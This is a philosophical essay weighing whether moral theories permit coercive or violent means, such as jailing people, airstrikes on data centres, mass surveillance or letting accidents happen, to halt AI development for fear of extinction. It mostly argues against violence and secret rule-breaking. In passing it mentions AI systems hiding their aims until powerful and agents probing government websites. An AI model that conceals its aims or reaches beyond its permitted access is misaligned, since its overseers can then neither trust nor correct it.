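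Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher who coined the word "consequentialism", wrote in 1958 that anyone who thought it an open question whether to execute an innocent man for the sake of the outcome had a corrupt mind, and that she did not want to argue with them. But she didn't treat every right as absolute. She thought you might justly blow up a man's machine without his permission if that would divert a flood. An absolutist of her kind could therefore approve of seizing a data centre's chips, and would object only if the government punished innocent people.

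According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The saying applies literally to extinction, though people usually take it as an exaggeration. The absolutist can reply that she wouldn't be the one destroying the world, and that if saving enough lives could justify convicting an innocent man, his rights would protect him only until enough lives were at stake.

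This reply is weaker than usual when the catastrophe is extinction, because the innocent man would die too. Like Jim's captives, he gains little from a constraint that protects him only until somebody else kills him, and he might well prefer prison. But this holds only if the catastrophe is nearly certain. If its probability is 10%, leaving him alone gives him a 90% chance of going on with his life.

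### Constraints that give way

Many deontologists think absolutism is too demanding. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends threshold deontology, the view that a constraint holds only until the harm of keeping it becomes large enough. If the threshold lies between two and a thousand lives, for example, this view permits torturing an innocent person to save a thousand others but not to save two. Nozick, who mostly avoids the question, calls the kind of disaster that might override his side constraints "catastrophic moral horror".

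The threshold for overriding a constraint can be the same for every constraint, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The second seems more plausible, because it should take less to justify jailing an essayist for a month than to justify killing a night guard.

According to *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19*, the main human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, but not others. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the emergency must threaten the life of the nation. Even then, a government may not suspend the bans on torture and slavery or the right to freedom of thought. It may restrict freedom of expression, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state facing such an emergency over AI might therefore lawfully stop people from publishing training methods temporarily, but not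 from thinking about them.

Many people accepted similar reasoning during the pandemic. *Return to Status Quo Ante* argues that we normally balance well-being against freedom, but that in an emergency like COVID-19 respecting certain freedoms would have led to too many deaths. But staying at home for some weeks is a much smaller loss than a wrongful conviction, so we can learn little from the pandemic about the strongest constraints.

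Some philosophers think that permissions, like constraints, have thresholds. You may refuse to give up everything you own to save one stranger, but perhaps not to save a million. An AI researcher is normally free to choose her career without asking whether another would do more good. If her work seriously endangered everyone, she might be morally required to resign, even if nobody had the right to force her to.

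### Supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, gives the best-known account of when a constraint yields to disaster. He normally condemns deliberate attacks on civilians, but makes an exception for what he calls a supreme emergency, which must satisfy two conditions:

1. Gravity: the danger is of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people.
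2. Imminence: the danger is close.

Neither condition is sufficient alone, and even together they don't permit attacks on innocent people while there are other ways to fight and win. Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. He argues, with hesitation, that this could justify bombing German cities. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, but most of them died later, when Britain was no longer in such danger.

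Walzer says that an emergency overrides rights without cancelling them. The people in the cities kept their right not to be bombed, and those who bombed them bear guilt for it. He later thought that nothing less than the threat of "communal death" could justify such bombing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*.

Human extinction clearly meets the condition of gravity, though some lesser disasters that people include in their estimates of AI risk might not. A severe recession caused by AI would do enormous harm, but it wouldn't threaten the death of a people.

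Imminence is harder to judge. Suppose a poison kills in ten years but the antidote works only today. The emergency is today, even though the death is years away. Similarly, the last chance to stop a superintelligence might come years before it harmed anyone. It therefore seems better to ask how soon ordinary measures will stop working than how soon people will die. By that standard, nobody has shown that the emergency has arrived. Neither the Sanders bill nor the Sobel bill has become law, and the United States and China have not agreed to anything like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A government that hasn't tried licensing developers can't justify jailing essayists as a last resort.

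Campaigners may answer that once ordinary measures have clearly failed, it will be too late. Churchill reasoned in much the same way in the winter of 1939, when he called Britain's situation a supreme emergency and proposed mining neutral Norway's waters to cut off the iron ore that Germany was shipping along the coast. Walzer objects that the British were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avoid defeat. They laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had known of the plans for months, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. Acting early on a guess about what an opponent will do can also be fatal.

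AI also differs from Walzer's examples because nobody intends the catastrophe. *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) considers a village where people live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu virus is emerging. The villagers don't know about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to prevent a pandemic is to isolate them by force or make them take drugs with sometimes lethal side effects. AI developers, like the villagers, mean no harm, but they have had plenty of warning.

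Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine could cover such cases but doubts it is defensible. It seems to let a small community save itself by causing more deaths around the world than it has members, provided no other community is wiped out. This objection doesn't arise if the threat is extinction, since every community would disappear. Sandin also worries that, in the chaos of an emergency, people who break a constraint may cause something worse than the disaster they feared, and this worry still applies when the threat is extinction.

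Another difficulty is that both sides can claim an emergency. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks whether our enemies could use the doctrine too. An American or Chinese leader might believe that losing the race to superintelligence would mean permanent foreign rule, and so claim the right to build it at once, whatever the danger to everyone else. But Walzer allows extreme measures only if they don't cause an even worse disaster, and risking human extinction to save one nation's independence seems to fail that test.

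Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exception as tightly limited. Under those limits, the exception permits very little when applied to AI as it stands in late 2026.

### Why here and not somewhere else?

Anyone who sets a threshold has to say where it is. If you may torture an innocent person to save a thousand people, why not to save nine hundred? The philosophers Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander have argued that any threshold would be arbitrary.

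The usual reply is that many real differences have no sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but some men are plainly bald. In the same way, five lives may plainly be too few to justify killing an innocent person, and eight billion plainly enough, even if no particular number in between marks the change. This answers the demand for an exact number but doesn't explain why there should be a threshold at all.

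A threshold deontologist can explain why a large enough catastrophe overrides a constraint by treating both the victim's right and the lives at stake as reasons. On this view, the right is a very strong reason, but the lives together become a stronger reason as their number grows, and at some point they outweigh the right. This seems sensible, but it makes constraints look more like the things a consequentialist weighs.

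Alexander also points out an odd result just below the threshold. Suppose you may kill an innocent man to save a thousand people but not to save 999. A bomb threatens 999 people in a building, and you can stop it only by killing him. If you lure one more person inside, a thousand people are in danger, so apparently you may now kill the man and save them all.

The deontologist can reply that we should judge the whole plan. The last person was safe until you lured her in, so the plan kills one man to save 999, too few to justify the killing. This answers deliberate cheating, but if she wanders in by accident, her arrival does decide whether the man may be killed. A consequentialist has to accept something similar, because one more person can always decide the matter when the reasons on two sides are nearly balanced. If a trolley will kill one person whichever track it takes, the consequentialist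 has no reason to turn it. If a second person then steps onto the main track, the consequentialist must turn it and kill the man on the other.

A third objection is that the view becomes consequentialism above the threshold. Walzer himself says that in a supreme emergency "a certain kind of utilitarianism reimposes itself". A critic will ask why outcomes decide the matter when a million lives are at stake but not when five are.

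The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding threshold may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself. For example, she might count a killing she commits as a thousand deaths. This consequentialism would still be unusual, because my killing someone would count as a thousand deaths in my calculation but only one in yours. It would also forbid me to kill one person to prevent five murders, as the constraint was meant to do.

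Threshold deontology and consequentialism can also differ above the threshold. Suppose you have killed one innocent person to save a thousand, and by killing another you could save two more. An ordinary consequentialist would kill the second person, but a threshold deontologist can hold that each killing must itself save a thousand people. If she doesn't, the objection succeeds, because after the first killing she would reason as a consequentialist does.

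### When the catastrophe may never happen

Few people think superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, so a threshold deontologist has to decide how to count a catastrophe that is only possible. One way is to count expected lives, as Bostrom does. If a constraint gives way to save a million lives, and extinction would kill eight billion people, the necessary reduction in risk is

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

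or 0.0125 percentage points. Other thresholds give these results:

| Lives at which the constraint gives way | Reduction in extinction risk that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.0000125 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 100 million | 1.25 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 12.5 percentage points |

These figures count only people now alive. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, reducing the risk by a hundred-millionth of a percentage point would save a million lives in expectation, and the constraint would protect almost nobody.

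Suppose convicting an innocent engineer would make other developers slightly more careful and lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9875%. The government may convict him under the million-life standard. His conviction would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, but he would certainly go to prison. Most of us would find this much harder to accept than convicting one man to save a million people who would otherwise definitely die.

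A deontologist could instead require that the catastrophe be more likely than not. Hardly any measure would then qualify, since even Amodei's highest estimate is 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares might still think the condition is met, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. But the rule is too strict. If a bomb had a 40% chance of destroying a city, it would be strange to say that no constraint could be overridden to stop it just because the odds were below 50%.

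What the rule permits also depends on whether we assess dangers separately or together. Suppose two secret projects each have an independent 40% chance of causing extinction, and the government can stop either only by breaking a constraint. If it assesses each project separately, it may not stop either, because 40% is too low. But if it assesses them together, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%, which is high enough that it may break both constraints.

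In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) raised the reverse of this problem for people who aren't sure whether an act would break a constraint. An absolutist who doesn't want to ban driving may permit acts whose chance of breaking the constraint is below a threshold, such as 10%.

Now suppose two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but not one who has no idea what he is doing. The evidence suggests that both are murderers, but each has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, since 6% is below the limit, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

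1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 11.6%,

so you may not shoot both. You could try judging each shot separately, but then suppose you have only one bullet and are skilled enough to kill both men with it. That single act carries an 11.6% risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

Three other philosophers, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, replied that the limit should apply to each person's rights rather than to the act. Each skier faces a 6% risk of being shot while innocent, so you wrong neither by shooting both. Criminal courts work roughly this way. If a government prosecuted fifty people under a ban on superintelligence and each had a 6% chance of being innocent, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was innocent. We wouldn't release all fifty for that reason, though we might well want a stricter limit than 6%.

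The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that, even with this reply, the problem returns if one person faces several small risks, each below the limit. The philosopher Michael Huemer adds that the rule requires us to expose a thousand people to a 9% risk of wrongful death rather than one person to an 11% risk, even though about ninety innocent people would then die.

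One way to avoid a cut-off is to cap how much saving lives can count. Suppose saving any number of people is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. The constraint then rules out any act that is certain to kill an innocent person, even to save Bostrom's trillions of future people, but up to a 10% risk of killing one can be acceptable if the benefit is large enough. But a cap also makes saving one person count for less if you have already saved others, and it is hard to see why her life should matter less for that reason.

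None of these rules is satisfactory. I think the best policy for a government is to require a substantial chance that the measure itself will prevent the catastrophe, to judge related measures together, and to treat the required chance as vague. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point would not justify convicting the engineer, though cutting it by twenty points might justify a great deal.

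### Only as much harm as necessary

If rights remain in force when an emergency overrides them, a government must justify every bit of harm it does, so even when the danger passes the threshold, it must choose the least harmful measure that would work.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, chip inspections would lower it to 2%, and jailing essayists as well would lower it to 1.9%. A minister can't justify the arrests by citing the full 8.1-point reduction, because they contribute only 0.1 points. If hiring more inspectors would achieve the same 0.1-point reduction, she isn't justified in arresting anyone. But 0.1 points still amounts to eight million lives, so a minister who counts expected lives may have to rely heavily on finding a gentler alternative.

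The measure must also have a real prospect of working. *Contracting for Catastrophe* questions whether this was true of the American government's detention of many citizens of Japanese descent during the Second World War. The Supreme Court upheld the policy, but it is very doubtful that the detentions helped protect the country. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid each surviving detainee $20,000. Even if the detentions had been necessary, the detainees would have had a claim to compensation, because they had done nothing to lose their rights.

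What counts as a real prospect is less clear. Sandin points out that people facing destruction will naturally try anything, including a drug that almost certainly won't stop the virus. But it would be wrong to expose the villagers to great danger to make everyone else very slightly safer. Proportionality requires comparing the measure's harm to its victims with both what it can realistically achieve and the size of the disaster.

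Coleman (2015) argues in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* that a supreme emergency needs no special rules, because we already understand when it can be right to violate people's rights. That seems largely true of AI. A government should ask the same questions before jailing essayists as before quarantining a village, including when it must release the people it confines.

### Deciding without knowing which theory is right

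So far we have asked what follows if a particular moral theory is true. But suppose someone thinks consequentialism has a 30% chance of being right, and a deontological theory that forbids jailing the essayists has a 70% chance. She still has to decide whether to support jailing them.

Simply following the moral theory you think most likely seems reckless. If you thought it 51% likely that an animal had no moral standing, you still shouldn't torture it for a trivial benefit.

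A more common proposal is to weigh the theories, multiplying how good or bad each says an act is by the probability that the theory is true. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose the arrests would save eight million expected lives, as in the last example, and the deontologist regards them as being as bad as letting 10,000 people die. The calculation is then:

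- in favour: 0.3 × 8,000,000 = 2,400,000
- against: 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000

The case for the arrests is over three hundred times stronger, although she thinks they are probably wrong. She would have to support them even if she gave consequentialism only a 0.2% chance of being right. If she also counted Bostrom's future people, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance would be enough. The theory with the largest stakes determines her choice, however unlikely she thinks it is.

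Weighing moral theories by credence can also favor the constraint. If an absolutist regards punishing the innocent as infinitely bad, even a tiny credence in absolutism makes punishing one innocent person worse in expectation than losing any finite number of lives. Someone who accepts this kind of weighing should be uneasy that adding a theory she barely believes can reverse the result.

It is also unclear where the figure of 10,000 comes from. A Kantian says that murder and lying are both wrong, not that murder is ten times as wrong. Some philosophers conclude that we can't compare stakes across theories at all. Ted Lockhart suggested a way round this, which is to score the best available option as 1 and the worst as 0 under each theory. With three options, the invented scores might be:

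| Option | Consequentialism (30%) | Deontology (70%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, and jail for essayists | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Inspections only | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.915 |
| No restriction | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Inspections alone win easily, although neither theory ranks them first. Choosing an option like this is often sensible under uncertainty. In an example from Frank Jackson, a doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will partly cure him. Of the other two, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should give him the partial cure, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

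Lockhart's method stops the theory with the largest stakes from automatically determining the choice, but perhaps it goes too far. With only two options, the theory with 70% credence would always determine the choice, whether the other theory's supporters expected one death or eight billion. The method can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than another available series according to every theory she takes seriously.

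A bargain between moral theories may do better. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Here thirty of the hundred delegates would be consequentialists. They couldn't outvote the others, and they wouldn't get more seats however large the stakes were, but they could trade. Since they care so much about extinction, they might give way on smaller questions, such as when to keep a promise that does no good. In return, the deontologists might accept strict inspections and a low cap on computing power, which they dislike but don't regard as seriously wrong. The deontologists would be much less likely to trade away the essayists' freedom.

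The result would depend on what happens if the delegates can't agree. If AI development simply continued, the consequentialists would be desperate for a deal and might accept weak inspections. If all development stopped until the delegates reached agreement, the consequentialists could hold out for better terms.

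## Which means may be used to stop AI development

Someone who gives weight to several moral theories, as in a moral parliament, would have deontological reasons to protect the essayists. A consequentialist who is sure of her view gives those reasons no weight and rules out no kind of act in advance. With eight billion lives at stake, anything that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves eighty million people in expectation, so it is fair to ask what she would refuse to do to stop AI development.

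Some opponents of AI regulation have turned this into an argument that the danger can't be real:

1. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, any act that stopped it would be justified.
2. Violence against the people who build AI would stop it.
3. So anyone who believes in the danger must approve of such violence.
4. Such violence is plainly wrong, so the danger must be imaginary.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the other steps are right, because whether a machine could kill us doesn't depend on what people might do if they believed it could. The second step also seems false, and a consequentialist can't approve of the violence without that step.

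### Violence by private individuals

After somebody attacked Sam Altman's house in April 2026, Yudkowsky (2026) condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and tried to persuade anyone tempted to copy it that violence would not save the world. He co-founded the institute that published the draft treaty and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, so his opposition to violence does not come from underrating the danger.

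His main reason is that everyone involved is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, his employers would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. No researcher holds a secret that the others couldn't find, so losing one researcher would delay the next discovery by perhaps a few months.

Partial success also achieves less here than in many other causes. A campaigner who prevents one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air even if she achieves nothing else. But stopping 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity. Stopping it in one place would protect nobody either, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous to Californians as one built in California.

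Yudkowsky overstates this a little, since even a short delay can be useful. The political effects of an attack therefore matter too. He says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police, and that violent ones lose the sympathy of voters and politicians. One reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another objected that successful rebels write the history books, so we may forget how violent they were. The evidence that attacks don't help thus seems stronger than the evidence that they do harm. But a worldwide ban needs the support of legislators in many countries, and attacks that frighten them seem unlikely to win it.

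Some people who want faster AI development have taunted campaigners for not turning violent. Yudkowsky advises young readers to notice who is inviting them to fight, since people rarely taunt an opponent into doing something that would help him.

Opposing attacks because they would fail seems to imply that they would be acceptable if they worked. When critics drew that conclusion, Yudkowsky denied having said it and referred them to an essay he wrote in 2008, which gives a consequentialist reason for rejecting them even if they would work.

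A deontologist can object more directly that the attacker has no right to hurt his victim. She may also think that developers wrong everyone they endanger, like a taxi driver who accelerates towards a gap in a bridge. But a passenger may grab the handbrake only because that stops the car and nothing gentler will. Attacking one executive doesn't stop AI development, and legislators haven't yet tried the gentler measures. An attack would also endanger families and neighbours who have wronged nobody.

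### Force backed by law

Yudkowsky begins his essay with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all taxation rests on guns. If you refuse to pay, refuse the fine and then try to escape from jail, somebody will shoot you. A treaty against superintelligence would also rest on force, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be dishonest to pretend otherwise.

He distinguishes lawful from lawless force by whether people can predict and avoid it. Lawful force comes from a few sources, whose rules are simple enough for almost anyone to learn. It may still be unjust, as when a lord takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest, but the peasant at least knows what he must do to be left alone. Nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might attack him. A consequentialist has good reason to care about this difference, because random violence injures its victims and frightens everyone else, whereas a threat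 injures no one if everyone heeds it.

A reader replied that governments aren't always predictable and that their opponents sometimes are. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king was breaking. This seems right, so the distinction supports clear and general laws rather than whatever a government happens to do. If the American officials who banned Claude Fable in June had as poor a rationale as Liron Shapira thought, other developers could learn little from the ban about what to avoid.

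The distinction is harder to apply to countries that never sign the treaty. In 2023, Yudkowsky's TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was assembling the chips for such a run, he wrote, the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Two days later, he explained that he meant the risk of the other country retaliating, and that nobody should use nuclear weapons first.

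His position in 2026 is much the same, though he puts more weight on diplomacy and on giving warning. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he says, the United States and China should tell it plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut down. He wants plain words because he thinks several wars began when a government misread a threat, as Hitler did over Poland. But a clear warning doesn't help much if the other government doesn't believe it, and Hitler's foreign minister had assured him that the British were bluffing.

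Readers have argued since 2023 about whether Yudkowsky's proposal is a call for violence. One reader, discussing the article on LessWrong, compared it to robbery because the treaty's members would impose their will on a country that had never agreed to the treaty. Another argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a state that refused to sign the convention against biological weapons and then built some could expect a similar response. Yudkowsky concedes that most treaties bind only those who sign them and that his proposal is extraordinary. He cites Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent.

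The lack of consent doesn't seem decisive. Domestic laws also bind people who never agreed to them, and a state that endangers the whole world can't reasonably insist that others need its permission to object. Fairness matters more. If the treaty's members continued their own secret projects while bombing other people's, they would be protecting a monopoly, and the smaller country could fairly call that conquest.

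Whether a strike would save lives depends on the danger from that particular data centre, which may be much smaller than the danger from AI in general. Imagine a 10% chance that the strike leads to a nuclear war in which a billion people die. That is 100 million expected deaths, so if we count only people now alive, the data centre would have to carry a risk of extinction of at least

100,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25%

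to justify the strike. If its risk was 0.1%, leaving it alone would cost eight million expected lives, and the strike would be a terrible mistake.

Counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives changes the answer, because a 0.1% risk of extinction then means an expected loss of ten trillion lives, far more than a billion. Someone who counts those lives will therefore agree with Yudkowsky that preventing extinction matters more than preventing a nuclear war from which humanity would recover. But the war might also cause extinction. If the strike had a 10% chance of starting a war, and the war had a 1% chance of ending humanity, the strike would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, as much as it removed.

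### Watching everyone

Governments cannot use force against a project they have not found. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers how far they might have to go to find such projects. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this in advance. If anyone could have made a bomb cheaply at home, Bostrom thinks civilisation could hardly have survived, because in a population of billions somebody would have used one.

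His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This has three features:

- governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns;
- no institution can reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate;
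- people have such varied motives that some would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what a remedy for the first might require. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers interpret the recordings, and officials step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that if this cost about $140 a person each year, it would take less than 1% of the world's income. He doesn't recommend building it now. He thinks the world's vulnerability would give us a reason for such measures, but that other considerations could outweigh it, including how a tyrant could use them.

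Many critics find that last danger decisive. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that a world government created to prevent other disasters could make permanent totalitarianism more likely. The panopticon would make such a regime very hard to overthrow. Bostrom also counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, which is far short of extinction. A consequentialist who thinks humanity would recover from such a disaster but never from totalitarianism should reject the panopticon on outcomes alone.

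Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, complained in 2021 that scholars in their field too readily dismiss stopping a dangerous technology as unrealistic. Their objection is a good one for AI, because inspectors can monitor data centres without monitoring private homes. Yudkowsky likewise denies that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons without controlling most people's daily lives, and hardly anyone would notice a law against spending billions on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre.

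His comparison may fail if better algorithms eventually let people build dangerous systems outside data centres. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what kind of ban could protect humanity for thousands of years. A ban that allowed current systems but nothing stronger would have a blurry boundary. A broader ban would forbid machine learning. The broadest would outlaw programming languages, and enforcing it would require something close to Bostrom's panopticon.

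The panopticon would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a thousand people in the world are secretly trying to build a superintelligence, and the system flags 99% of them but only one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 990 guilty people and about eight million innocent ones. Officials would have to investigate roughly eight thousand people for each real offender they found, and every investigation would give them a chance to abuse their power.

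### Letting harm happen

Cappelen and colleagues think AI accidents are among the most plausible routes to a ban. A bad enough accident could convince governments that the danger is real and give them an obvious moment to act together. It would have to be large, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to dismiss as fixable with a small adjustment. Smaller accidents are more likely to happen but less likely to lead to a ban. When OpenAI's agents probed American government websites in 2026, the company paused some of its training, but no legislature passed a ban.

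Safety research might make a larger catastrophe more likely by preventing a smaller one. In an example that Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. Without the tool, the city would have been destroyed, but the survivors might have banned AI in time.

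Put some invented numbers on it. The city has 100,000 inhabitants, a ban would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and the city's destruction would raise the chance of a ban by one point. Then the expected gain from letting it happen is

8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 4,000,000 lives,

forty times as many as the city would lose. A consequentialist who trusted these numbers would have to withhold the tool.

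Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They don't recommend letting accidents happen for this purpose, because preventing a given accident certainly prevents its harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But they also say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable for accidents to requiring licences beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

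Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban in time. Companies will describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, a very large one may come too late, and a system that hides its aims until it is powerful may give no warning.

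Cappelen and colleagues answer that they don't support causing accidents, or even allowing them in the morally important sense. In their view, everybody fails to do everything possible to prevent accidents, but you allow harm in this sense when people ordinarily expect you to help and you know you could have prevented it.

This is a fair defence of someone who campaigns for a ban after an accident she couldn't have prevented. Reformers have often won fire regulations after fires without being accused of wanting people to be hurt. But the defence doesn't cover an engineer who withholds the tool in the Crucial Scenario, because preventing such disasters is her job. It is also hard to apply to an official who chooses a system of regulation partly because it will prevent fewer accidents, since she would be leaving in danger people the public expects her to protect.

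Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Unions have far more members than organisations concerned with AI safety, and it is harder to dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. But if jobs disappear slowly, governments can buy off discontent, and workers may blame themselves for not having retrained. The strategy therefore works better if automation is fast. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain", and suggest that in the short run the strategy's supporters might have to oppose measures that would ease it, such as job protection, taxes on the use of AI or a universal basic income.

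They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but think it better than exploiting accidents. Firms may normally replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation makes nearly everyone richer in the long run. But the comparison with ordinary automation seems mistaken. An ordinary employer would be just as pleased if the workers she dismissed found better jobs the next day, whereas this strategy fails unless the workers it displaces suffer, so it uses them as the surgeon uses the young man. The strategy also aims to freeze AI before it can threaten more jobs, which would cut short the long-run benefits that are supposed to excuse the harm.

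A consequentialist might still accept the strategy if it worked, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence on Chinese policy, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy comes to depend on it. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities.

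Their plan would also have to stay secret. Unions wouldn't follow leaders who had helped put their members out of work, so one group of campaigners would have to speed up automation while another organised the resistance. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could arrange this without the public finding out. If people did find out, they would have reason to distrust the next warning about AI, even if it were true.

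### Why a consequentialist might refuse to make exceptions

The consequentialist has so far had to reject each bad plan by showing that it wouldn't work. Many consequentialists think this is the wrong way to decide and favour indirect consequentialism, the view that we should use outcomes to choose rules or habits and then let those guide particular acts. A driver who stops at every red light will sometimes wait at an empty crossroads, but she is less likely to crash than one who decides at each light whether to stop.

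Yudkowsky applied this to serious wrongs in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the 2008 essay to which he referred his critics. He argued that evolution has left people prone to self-deception. A revolutionary sincerely believes that he should take power because the present rulers are corrupt, takes it, and then behaves as they did, because ancestors who followed this pattern left more descendants. A later summary of the essay describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". A person who knows this about herself has a consequentialist reason to distrust the thought that she, unlike everyone else, should break the rules for the common good.

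How much she should distrust it depends on how rare good exceptions are. Let one in every thousand serious wrongs that people contemplate for the greater good be truly justified. Even if people recognise 90% of the justified cases and are fooled by only 5% of the others, the chance that someone who feels convinced is right is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 1.8%.

The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever justified cases are much rarer than mistakes. In those conditions, feeling certain is poor evidence that an act is justified, and a rule against ever acting on that feeling will usually do better than acting on it.

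The problem gets worse when many people face the same decision. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, several scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a dangerous virus and must each decide whether to publish how they did it. All of them mean well, but their judgements vary, and any one of them can publish alone. The decision therefore rests with whoever is most optimistic about publishing, even if the rest are right that it would be a disaster. If each of twenty people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking that some drastic act would help, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With a hundred people it is over 99%.

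The three philosophers propose a principle of conformity. A person who could act alone, but sees that others in the same position have held back, should take the others' restraint as evidence of being wrong, or let the group decide. This counts strongly against private violence, since thousands of people fear superintelligence and nearly all of them reject attacks. It also gives states a reason to decide together before striking a data centre.

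The curse also applies to AI companies. If any of several companies could build a superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first, so the same reasoning supports a law that takes the decision away from individual companies. The opposite curse arises when every country can veto a treaty, because the country with the strongest objections then decides for everyone.

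Following rules also lets other people trust you. A safety researcher who would falsify a result to win a ban can't reassure anybody even when her results are sound. Henry Sidgwick saw that a utilitarian might avoid this loss of trust by breaking the rules secretly while recommending them in public. But secrets leak, and people who know that a movement approves of secret exceptions will discount whatever it tells them.

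### Hooker's code

These arguments treat rules as useful tools. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker goes further and uses rules to define right and wrong. On his theory, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if about 90% of people in each new generation, everywhere in the world, came to accept it and feel bound by it. Hooker measures that value by people's well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off. He also counts the effort of teaching the code, so a code that would be excellent if everyone mastered it could still be rejected because it is too complicated to teach to children.

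The code would forbid the surgeon to cut up the young man, even when no one would know, because patients would avoid hospitals if surgeons felt free to do so. It would also forbid killing, stealing, lying and breaking promises in most circumstances.

Hooker adds a rule that we prevent disasters, and following it can require us to break other rules. We should break a promise, for example, if that is the only way to save a great many lives. His theory resembles threshold deontology, except that he explains the threshold by what would happen if people in general accepted it. He doesn't say exactly how bad a disaster must be to justify breaking the other rules.

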